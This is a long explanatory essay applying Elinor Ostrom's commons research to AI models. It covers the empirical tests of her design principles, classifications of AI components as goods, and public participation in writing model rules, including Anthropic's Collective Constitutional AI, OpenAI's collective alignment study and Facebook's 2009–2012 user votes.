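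6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes. In Valencia, Spain, elected representatives of the irrigators meet on Thursdays outside the cathedral, hear complaints about water in public and decide them on the spot.

7. Recognition by the government of the users' right to organise. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957. Villagers lost the legal power to keep others out, and the forests suffered. The government later began handing them back to groups of local users.

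8. For resources that belong to a larger system, several layers of organisation. Nine of the Philippine zanjeras draw on one river. Each runs its own canals, and a federation of all nine organises the repeated rebuilding of the dam they share.

Ostrom's principles do not specify particular rules. Törbel limited how many cows each household could graze, while fishers in Alanya drew lots for fishing spots, and neither rule would have worked in the other place. Ostrom did not think officials could apply the principles as a blueprint, and she regarded every rule change as an experiment that might fail.

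### How well the principles have held up

Ostrom drew up her list of principles after seeing which cases had lasted, so other researchers had to test it on cases she had not used. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. It also split three of them in two, making eleven, by separating the boundaries of the group from those of the resource, fit with local conditions from the balance of costs and benefits, and monitoring the users from monitoring the monitors. Each of the eleven, taken alone, was significantly correlated with success.

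Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, then asked which principles work in combination. They recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries) and used a stricter definition of success, which required a case to avoid both damage to the resource and serious conflict among its users. Of the 69 cases, 39 succeeded.

Successful cases averaged 8.7 of the eleven principles, and failures averaged 4.3. In irrigation, 30% of systems with fewer than six principles succeeded, compared with 86% of those with more than nine. The corresponding figures were 20% and 83% for forests, and 0% and 100% for fisheries.

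Both parts of the second principle, rules that fit local conditions and costs in proportion to benefits, had the strongest support. In all three kinds of resource, successful cases usually had both and failures rarely did. Graduated sanctions came next. Clear physical boundaries separated success from failure poorly, because 60 of the 69 cases had them, including at least 21 of the 30 failures. A community may still need clear boundaries, but they are often not enough to prevent failure.

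The other principles mattered more in some settings than in others. Clear rules about who belongs to the group mattered most for resources that move, such as tuna. Monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as trees, or where farmers can see who has taken water further up the canal.

Only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every principle. Information on graduated sanctions was missing for 21 cases, 12 of them fisheries, so the third-best result on the list depends heavily on forests and canals. Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis twice, treating principles with missing data first as absent and then as present. The most successful combinations changed, and the researchers warn against reading any one combination as a recipe. Their coding of the same case studies also sometimes differed from the earlier team's.

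Better data of this kind would still leave doubt about cause and effect. Ostrom drew her original list largely from institutions that had survived. The 2016 sample is an improvement because it includes failures, but it covers a commons only if a researcher chose to write about it. Groups that fell apart in their first few years, or never managed to organise, are seldom studied. If many of them also had clear boundaries, fair shares and graduated fines, the principles would look less effective than they do now.

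Success may also lead to the rules, or something else may cause both. People who already trust each other find it easier to agree on fines and to limit their catch. A fishery that is doing well can pay a guard. Baggio and colleagues describe their cases as snapshots, so they can't show whether the rules came before the success. A researcher coding a case study of a thriving village may also be quicker to assume it had a way of settling disputes.

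Laboratory experiments are useful here because researchers changed the rules and observed the effects. The results support letting participants talk to one another and, more tentatively, letting them choose their own rules. They provide little evidence about boundaries, layers of organisation or recognition by a government, because the game includes none of these.

Neither kind of evidence covers very large groups. The lasting commons in Ostrom's 1990 book involved between 50 and about 15,000 people, who mostly depended on the resource for their living and expected their children to do so too. Ostrom's handbook chapter *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* names the effects of group size and of differences among members as the two major unsolved puzzles in the theory. In a village, rule-breakers are neighbours whom everyone will meet again, and a fisher who changes trades loses a good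 deal. These conditions explain why people there keep their promises, but it is hard to say how large a group can become before its members stop doing so.

### Many centres of decision

For problems too large for a village to manage, Ostrom's answer was polycentric governance, in which several overlapping, partly independent bodies make decisions about the same matter. The term goes back to work on American cities by her husband, Vincent Ostrom, and two colleagues in 1961. In a metropolitan area with many small towns, a county and some special districts, each body can handle the problems that match its size, although the arrangement looks chaotic.

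Nobody can reliably predict how a change of rules will affect a fishery. If a national ministry picks one rule for the whole coast and gets it wrong, the whole coast suffers. If forty harbours try different rules, some will fail, and the others can learn from them. But harbours left entirely to themselves also do badly, because some never organise and fish swim from one harbour's waters to the next. So Ostrom wanted larger bodies to settle conflicts among the local ones, supply scientific information, check their performance and regulate whatever crosses their borders.

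Water users near Los Angeles governed a shared aquifer, the West Basin, without an owner or government department running it. Several hundred cities, companies and others pumped from it, and by the middle of the twentieth century sea water was seeping in. No pumper could stop this alone. The users formed an association, obtained a technical survey and took one another to court, then negotiated the cuts among themselves and had the court make the settlement binding. A state official reported how much each of them pumped, and voters created a district that could tax pumping to pay for refilling the aquifer. The city of Hawthorne resisted the agreement for years, and without the court and the state official there would have been little to enforce it.

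Pumpers in the Mojave Desert tried something similar over a far larger area with several loosely connected basins, but they gave up their lawsuit in the 1970s without solving the overuse. Bargaining was harder there, and many users had little reason to care about water levels far away.

Polycentric governance also fails when users can move faster than the bodies meant to govern them. In 2006 Fikret Berkes and other marine scientists described fishing fleets and buyers as "roving bandits" that deplete one stock and move on to the next. In their clearest example, growing demand in Japan spread the sea urchin trade from coast to coast, and stocks such as Maine's collapsed. Maine's lobster harbours had generations to settle who fished where, but the urchin boom lasted only a few years. A patchwork of local rules even helps such fleets and buyers, since they can always find a place with weaker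 rules or none.

Several authorities can also leave a problem unattended because each assumes that another is responsible. A higher authority can also take over a local body's powers or stop recognising it, as happened with the forests of Nepal. The national government that protects a village's right to organise is usually also best able to end that right.

Shared resources are hardest to govern when there is no higher authority to turn to. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues count large resources that depend on international cooperation among the most difficult to manage. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost and receives a small part of the benefit. Cities, provinces and groups of countries can still act without waiting for a treaty, as Ostrom later urged them to do. But they have no equivalent of the California court, which could bind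 the pumpers who would not sign.

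## Is a widely used AI model that kind of resource?

Maine's lobster fishers and the pumpers of the West Basin had to make rules because it was hard to keep anyone out and because whatever one person took was lost to the others. A service such as ChatGPT looks different on both counts, since OpenAI can shut out anyone and answering one person's question doesn't leave less of the model for the next. But some parts of a model service are much more like a fishery than others.

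### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by whether the provider can keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, describes how economists went from two categories to four. In 1954 Paul Samuelson separated private goods, such as food, from public goods, such as national defence, which protects people whether or not they pay for it. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which members can share and the club can deny to non-members. In 1977 Elinor and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people out of, like public goods, but can be used up, like private goods. They also treated both properties as matters of degree, so a good can be close to the border between two categories or move from one to the other.

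| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, cars, an hour on an AI chip | Club goods: theatres, private clubs, a hosted assistant with capacity to spare |
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater, and in some respects web text and AI benchmarks | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, weights that anyone can download |

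### Sorting the parts of a model

A model's weights are a file, and copying a file takes nothing from the original. As long as the developer keeps the file on its own servers, nobody else can use it without permission. Once the developer publishes it, anyone can copy it and no one can recall the copies. Publishing the weights therefore changes what kind of good they are, which fits the Ostroms' view, set out in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), that excludability depends on the technology and institutions of the time rather than on the nature of the good. For users, this means that either one company controls the weights or nobody does, whereas the villagers of Törbel could limit grazing on their pasture, though it took effort and cooperation.

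Published weights don't benefit everyone equally either. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn that without shared computing and local expertise, an open model can leave poorer countries as dependent as before. According to one of the report's forewords, the UN-backed scheme for certifying digital public goods had not yet formally recognised any AI system.

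Chips are the clearest private good. A chip that is busy with one request can't serve another, and its owner can meter its use and refuse anyone access. Garrido-Merchán therefore expects compute to be privately controlled normally, and pooling to be an exception that people have to build and defend.

A hosted assistant is a club good until it gets crowded, like a theatre with a limited number of seats. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) gives each service a congestion threshold, q\*, and measures spare capacity as q\*/(q\* + Q), where Q is the number of users. This is close to 1 when the service is almost empty and 0.5 when it reaches its threshold. In the model, the firm chooses how much to restrict access. It tightens access until the extra profit equals what it loses in future users, technology and reputation, and the service ends up more closed than would be best for society.

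Zhang and Zhang then combined capacity, openness and side effects on society into one index. Meta's open-weight Llama scored 0.77, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 0.63 and ChatGPT 0.38. OpenAI's own models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The ranking of open above closed models is plausible, but the exact scores mean little. For example, Qwen scored only 0.30 for capacity, less than ChatGPT, because the index measures capacity by limits on requests to the hosted service, even though anyone can copy the model without reducing other people's access to it.

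Training data are closer to a fishery. Reading Wikipedia doesn't use it up, but Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, argue that people who get answers from a model may stop visiting the sites it learned from, and then stop contributing to them. Machine-written text of unknown quality also ends up in the same data. Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, call this a tragedy of the commons, because many developers draw on good writing while its unpaid writers have less reason to produce and check it. Both papers are mostly arguments about what could happen and contain little measurement of how far it has happened.

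Benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models, can spoil in a similar way. Anyone may download one, but if the questions end up in a model's training data, its score is no longer a good measure of its ability. Somebody has to replace the spoiled questions, and Garrido-Merchán observes that the well-resourced organisations that gain most from such shared tools contribute least to their upkeep.

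### A map of shared AI institutions

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy rests on the idea that every part of an AI system is scarce in some way, even where the information itself is not. Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, but documenting it, hosting it and defending its licence take labour that someone has to supply. The taxonomy is a grid. Its rows are five layers: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation (benchmarks, documentation and open software), and energy. Its columns are Ostrom's eight principles, recast as functions that an institution performs, which makes 40 cells. Real and proposed institutions cluster in ten places:

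| Type of institution | What it pools | Where it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust, whose trustee has a legal duty to the people the data describe | Data | Boundaries, disputes, right to organise |
| Data cooperative | Data | Fair costs and benefits, say in the rules, right to organise |
| Open dataset | Data, knowledge | Boundaries, fair costs and benefits, layers |
| Indigenous data sovereignty, where a people decides together about data on itself | Data | Boundaries, say in the rules |
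| Federated learning consortium, whose members train one model without pooling their records | Data, compute | Boundaries, say in the rules, monitoring |
| Public computing centre | Compute, energy | Monitoring, right to organise, layers |
| Open-weight collaboration, such as BigScience | Compute, models, knowledge | Boundaries, say in the rules, monitoring |
| Free software and shared knowledge | Knowledge | Fair costs and benefits, monitoring, layers |
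| Energy cooperative | Energy, compute | Fair costs and benefits, say in the rules |
| Public AI programme | All five | Say in the rules, right to organise, layers |

The right-hand column contains no graduated sanctions, which Garrido-Merchán rates the least developed of the eight functions. Most of these institutions can only expel a member. If a hospital sends corrupted updates to a jointly trained model, for example, the others can remove it but have few milder penalties.

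The ratings behind this finding, on a four-point scale from nascent to mature, are the author's own judgement of the published evidence. Garrido-Merchán calls them "a map, not a measurement". Another reader might well rate the same evidence differently, just as two teams of researchers coded the same fisheries and forests differently.

Garrido-Merchán also claims that an institution that shares only one layer will not last, because private owners can take back control through the layers it doesn't share. If a company publishes a model's weights but keeps the data secret and has the only computers large enough to train a successor, it still decides what the next version will be. Durable institutions would combine layers. For example, a data cooperative could supply the member control that a public computing centre lacks.

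The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for durability is thin. Garrido-Merchán doesn't compare how long institutions of each type survived. The examples for two of the types said to last, federated consortia and public AI programmes, are largely technical papers and a white paper. Free software, by contrast, pools a single layer and has lasted for decades. But Kostakis and Tympas (2025) write in *AI as commons* that volunteers built GNU/Linux hoping to spread power over technology, and it became a foundation of the largest technology companies while many contributors earned nothing directly. So sharing one layer can sustain a resource without changing who holds power over it.

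### An assistant with 50 million users

Suppose a company runs an assistant with 50 million users, keeps the weights private, rents the chips and writes the rules. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns Ostrom's eight principles into questions for groups that share data, and the same exercise works for this assistant.

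1. Boundaries. The operator has a list of accounts, so it knows roughly who belongs. What they share is harder to pin down, because the prompt, the filters and the weights all change. The operator could publish every change, but users would need outsiders to check the record.

2. Rules that fit, with costs in proportion to benefits. Metering makes it easy for the operator to charge heavy users more. A single set of behaviour rules won't suit both a hospital and a primary school, though organisations that deploy the assistant can adjust it within the operator's limits. The people whose writing trained the model usually get nothing back, which breaks the principle that contributors should benefit.

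3. A say in the rules. Direct participation is out of reach. If every user gave one hour a year to the rules, that would be 50 million hours, or the working time of about 28,000 full-time staff. Representatives could stand in, but their decisions bind the operator only if it agrees or a legislature requires it.

4. Monitoring. The operator can watch every user, while each user sees only their own conversations. Fishers in Alanya could spot a stranger's boat, but few people would want strangers reading their chats. Independent monitors who answer to users could inspect samples of the logs in confidence, if the operator or the law lets them in.

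5. Graduated sanctions. The operator can warn users, slow them down, suspend them and finally ban them, although a banned user may return under another name. Against the operator, users can do little except leave. Makridis and Ammons suggest that courts or specialised arbitration panels could impose penalties that rise with the severity and persistence of the harm. That would take a law or a contract that the company has signed.

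6. Cheap ways to settle disputes. The operator could afford this. If one user in a thousand contested a decision each year and each case took an hour, about 28 full-time staff could handle all 50,000. It would be harder to make them independent of the company that pays them.

7. The right to organise. In most democracies users can form an association without asking anyone. Ostrom worried about governments that override such groups, but a company can simply ignore this one. A legislature could require it to negotiate, as many countries require employers to bargain with unions.

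8. Several layers. Hospitals, schools and language communities could each choose their own prompt and filters on top of the same weights, and send delegates to a joint council. Ruhaak and colleagues suggest splitting a large data commons in much this way. A new version of the weights would still reach every group at once, so the groups couldn't make decisions about training separately.

The operator could therefore draw boundaries, charge fairly, hear disputes and discipline users on its own. Users could organise some of the layers themselves. But only the operator or the state can give users a binding say, access to the evidence and a penalty large enough to matter to the operator, and these matter most for whether users can trust the service.

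Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent, to build a model for the Māori language. It bought its own chips, trained the model locally and wrote a licence meant to stop others from using the data against the community. Kostakis and Tympas present this as proof that community-controlled AI is already viable. That is true for a group with one purpose, its own hardware and reasons to trust one another, but 50 million strangers using the same assistant have none of these.

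### Overuse is not the main danger

Hardin's herdsmen ruined their pasture by overgrazing it, but a model's weights don't wear out with use, and an operator that runs short of chips can raise prices or limit messages. Users have more reason to fear that someone will use the model to do harm, or that the operator will change it without telling them. The monitors Ostrom studied mostly watched for neighbours who took too much, and that kind of monitoring doesn't detect hidden changes by the operator.

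A widely used AI model does resemble a shared resource in one way, because one person's misuse can affect other users. Each person who finds a way around the safeguards gives the operator, or the government, a reason to restrict everyone else. The bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, led to everyone losing access to the model for almost three weeks and left them with a stricter filter.

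Research on knowledge commons gives a broader answer. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) applied what they had learned from fisheries and forests to scholarly information, where overuse was rarely the problem. They worried more that publishers, companies and governments would restrict access to knowledge that people had previously shared. They also distinguished ideas from the artifacts that carry them, such as articles and databases, and the facilities that store them, such as libraries and computers. In a chapter of their 2007 book on the subject, Levine recalls Thomas Jefferson's point that a person who passes on an idea still has it. Libraries, however, still need buildings and funding. In AI, published training methods are ideas, weights are artifacts and data centres are facilities, so each needs its own rules.

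Hess and Ostrom also explain why people may fail to govern even a resource that nobody is using up. Writing rules benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't help, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Monitoring people and punishing violations raise the same problem. A user who spends a month testing whether an assistant has secretly changed does all the work for a benefit shared by 50 million people. This dilemma fits AI better than the overgrazed pasture does, and it suggests that someone will have to pay the monitors.

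### The owner can say no

The communities Ostrom studied mostly owned their resource together or had a recognised right to use it, but an AI developer owns the weights and can refuse to share decisions about them.

Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg, legal scholars who adapted Ostrom's approach to knowledge and culture, start from a different idea of a commons. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, in *The Wealth of the Commons*, describes a commons as a way of managing a resource, rather than "a place" or "a thing", and says people construct it deliberately. Private owners can construct one, as companies do when they license their patents to a patent pool, a common fund from which a manufacturer of a complex product can get every permission it needs. On this view, a model that begins as private property can still become a commons.

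Patent owners gain from joining a pool because a product that needs fifty patents is hard to sell with only one of them. A developer that already controls its whole service gains much less by sharing control. To get a share of that control, users would need to offer something the developer wants. Huang and Siddarth suggested that individuals or communities who supply data for refining a model could receive a share in its ownership. One person's data are worth little to a developer, so users would have bargaining power only if many of them withheld their data together and the developer couldn't buy similar data elsewhere.

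### Outsiders bear much of the harm

When a criminal uses an assistant to write a scam, the victim may never have used the assistant. A users' council could vote for weaker filters because they are convenient, even if they lead to more harm to people who don't use it. Ostrom wanted larger governing bodies for similar cases, such as irrigators who let their drainage flood the next valley.

Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues (2026), in *Governing the Digital Commons*, introduce recent case studies in which the people making decisions have commercial interests and others may be harmed. In one, gaps in the rules of social media platforms let advertisers deceive people with scams and AI-generated fakes. Another concerns 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt while holding its customers' data. The researchers concluded that privacy depends on how a company governs data over time,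 not only on the conditions under which it first collected them. A DNA sample also carries information about relatives who never signed up. Giving outsiders seats on the governing body would help, but anyone could be the victim of a scam, so someone has to decide who represents potential victims. A wider range of interests also makes agreement harder, even among users alone.

### Fifty million users disagree

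Many customers own the firms that serve them, and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann has a theory of when this works. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, divides the people who deal with a firm into groups, such as customers, workers and investors, and asks which group should own it. If group j owns the firm, the total cost is

Oⱼ + C₁ⱼ + C₂ⱼ + … + Cₙⱼ.

Oⱼ is the cost of ownership to group j, including bearing risk, supervising managers and reaching decisions. Each C is the cost of dealings between the firm and one of the n groups when group j owns the firm. The best owner is the group with the lowest total of these costs.

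The cost of dealing with a firm is high when customers can't judge what they are buying. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers couldn't tell what was in commercial fertiliser, and investor-owned producers cheated them. So the farmers set up their own supply cooperatives, which had no reason to cheat them. Users of an AI assistant can't easily judge what they are getting either, so by this half of the theory they would make good owners.

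The other half points the opposite way. Hansmann finds that when a firm has more than a few owners, they almost always want the same thing. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though several would spread their risk, because members who all grow wheat rarely quarrel about how to run the firm. Co-owners are also bad at punishing one another, which he suggests is a likely reason why fast-food franchisees rarely own their franchisor together, though hardware shops often do. One bad restaurant damages the whole brand, so somebody has to be willing to expel its owner.

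An AI assistant's users have varied interests, like members of a cooperative who all grow different crops. A novelist wants violent scenes, a parent wants none, and a security researcher needs hacking techniques that a bank wants the model to withhold. If they all had to agree on the filters, they would spend a lot of time arguing, and a small, well-organised group might get its way. Hansmann thinks a non-profit can be the best solution where customers are too scattered to act as owners. Its managers can't keep the surplus, so they have less to gain by cheating people.

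*When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts that diverse interests lead to deadlock but disputes that this explains why one group usually holds control. It objects that the argument, if sound, would seem to apply to every kind of control right. But the costs of disagreement depend on what the owners have to decide. Fifty million people will not agree on what an assistant should refuse to write, but most of them would probably agree that its developer should tell them when it switches models, give notice before it retires a version and let them appeal a ban. On those questions they are more like the wheat farmers, and a council could represent them without first settling what the assistant may say.

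Fertiliser also shows that customers don't always need to own the firm. Investor-owned producers won the market back once buyers could judge quality, partly because federal law made producers disclose what was in the bag. If AI companies had to disclose as much about their models, and outsiders could verify it, users would have less need for a share of control. Buying fertiliser was simpler, though, because the contents of a bag, unlike an AI model, don't change after the sale.

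## Can users or the public write the rules a model follows?

The developer of an AI assistant has to choose rules for it even when its users disagree. Developers write those rules in ordinary language, so people without technical training can read them and could, in principle, draft them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each sought help with their rules from about a thousand people. Facebook went further in 2009 by promising its users votes that could bind the company.

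### How a sentence becomes behaviour

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to act as an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The workers' reasons mostly go unrecorded. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model makes many of these comparisons instead, guided by a written list of principles called a constitution.

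The training starts with harmful requests. The model answers them, criticises each answer against a principle from the list and rewrites it, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the better of each pair using an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices train a scoring program, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that score well. The principles change the assistant's weights through a great many small comparisons, so the effect of any one sentence in the list is hard to predict. The finished assistant doesn't look up the principles when someone asks it a question.

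*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours the written list because the public can understand and debate it, which they can hardly do with the choices of anonymous workers. OpenAI's Model Spec has the same advantage. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document is mainly for human readers and contains hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. Someone who dislikes a default can change it without persuading anyone else, so public decisions matter most for the hard rules and for the defaults that people don't change.

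### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, to train a model on rules that members of the public proposed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise.

A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance it by race with the company's tools. They also turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

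The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

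The researchers did not simply count votes to choose among them. Software sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two clusters, A and B, with A nearly twice the size of B. A statement's score was

P(agree | A) × P(agree | B),

the estimated chance that a random member of A agrees, multiplied by the same chance for B. Suppose 95% of A and 55% of B agree with a statement. A plain count gives it about 81% support, slightly ahead of a statement that 80% of each cluster accepts. But the scores are 0.52 and 0.64, so the statement with even support wins.

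Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas. The cut-off score was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% support in both clusters. They merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became the instruction quoted above.

Finally, Anthropic trained two versions of a model, one on the public constitution and the other on its standard constitution. It kept everything else the same, including the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

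### What the public's rules changed

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour to aim for more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful and judged the standard model slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time, and it was barely statistically significant. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. It was also more willing to answer some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was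 fake, it set out the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, which fits the participants' request for an impartial assistant.

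The exercise had little effect on the models people use. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for Claude. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, writes that a small internal team produced it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, among them legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the document doesn't settle who has to approve changes to it.

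Landemore reports that in 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to talk to nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. The interviewer asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, which is useful to know, but did not ask them to write rules.

### OpenAI's thousand reviewers

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge specific answers rather than propose general principles. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants lived in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. They could write their explanations in their own language but had to read English.

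The company then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is somewhat inflated. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect only the model's ability to guess what people like.

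Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the outcome. OpenAI clarified that the model may write persuasive political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards.

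OpenAI had reasonable grounds for declining. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt isn't thinking about what happens when a campaign sends a million tailored messages. But the company accepted a clearer wording of an existing policy and turned down or postponed the two changes that would have loosened its rules. It also never asked the participants whether its proposals matched what they had meant.

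In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of the same participants' work in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The release contains about 15,000 criteria, some written in advance and some by participants, for judging answers to 986 prompts. In a follow-up test, people preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers offer the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and do not treat them as rules for OpenAI's models.

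### Who sets the question, and whose answers count

The organisers of both exercises shaped the results before anyone voted. OpenAI chose the prompts, and Anthropic and its partner wrote the example statements, decided what was irrelevant and set the length of the list. Huang and colleagues doubt that their examples mattered much, because only the earliest voters were likely to see many of them, and they published their data so that others could check. The narrow scope of the exercises is harder to defend, because participants could influence how a model answers, but neither company asked them when it should withdraw an old model, how long it should keep their conversations or whether it may secretly weaken an answer.

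*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the 2023 process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because a large cluster can't push through a statement that a smaller one rejects. But it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to form a cluster. If 3% of participants are blind and otherwise vote like everyone else, the software groups them with the rest, and their objection to a statement barely lowers its score. The method is also better at blocking rules than at creating them, so a protection that a minority badly needs fails if the larger cluster is merely lukewarm about it.

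The OpenAI researchers had the same problem. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, and others wanted the Islamic context. The researchers released one version of the data that keeps such conflicts and another that reduces each prompt to about four compatible criteria. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A company that wants a single default has to narrow the criteria in a similar way, and whoever does this has a good deal of influence.

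### Advice and power

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, that measures how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The same company can be at different levels for different decisions.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone | A company writes its own rules |
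| 1 | Informs the organisation, which interprets the advice as it likes | Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under a procedure fixed in advance | An assembly drafts a rule, and the company must follow a set process to reject it |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The same rule, with no veto |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises, and binds | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
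| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | None yet |

The Community Forums are online discussions that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The largest, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and two later ones dealt with generative AI. Rose (2026), who worked on governance at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the forums have since grown into a consortium of several companies. More companies now consult the forums, which are still only advisory.

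By the same definitions, OpenAI's study also belongs at level 1. Anthropic could have reached level 2 in 2023 without recruiting more participants, by deciding in advance how to merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. Ovadya and colleagues don't think every decision should move to a higher level. If the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits the organisation to a bad decision.

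### When users had a binding vote

On paper, Facebook's 2009 promise was at least level 3. Early that year it changed its terms of service, and many users feared losing control of their personal information. It withdrew the changes after 150,000 of them formed a protest group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy organisation. Facebook then let its members choose between the existing terms and new documents that drew on their comments. The result would be binding only if 30% of active users took part, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009). Facebook held three votes in total.

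| Vote | Votes cast | Needed to bind | What voters chose | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 60 million | New documents, 74% | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | Old documents, 87% | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 300 million | Old documents, including the right to vote, 88% | Adopted the new ones and ended the votes |

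The first result comes from ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009), the second from Facebook and the third from ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). Raphael's *Facebook's Terms and the Future* reported that Facebook's general counsel said in 2009 that the company would consider lowering the threshold. Three years later, the company still applied the 30% rule, to more than four times as many users (Facebook, 2012).

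Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout, and the threshold made failure certain. But a lower threshold alone wouldn't have saved the votes, since even a 1% threshold would have required ten million people to vote in December 2012. One vote among a billion almost never changes the result, so few users had a reason to compare two long legal documents in the few days that each vote lasted. The few who did vote were self-selected, so Facebook could fairly argue that they didn't represent everyone else.

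Facebook did not back down after 589,141 people voted in 2012, although 150,000 protesters had persuaded it to do so in 2009. The protest threatened Facebook's reputation, while the rules of the vote specified exactly when the company could ignore the result.

### What GPT-4o's users won

ChatGPT's users have never had a vote, but some of them got OpenAI to reverse a decision by protesting. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had built their work around GPT-4o, and some had become emotionally attached to it. After they protested loudly online, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said within about a day that paying subscribers could have it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

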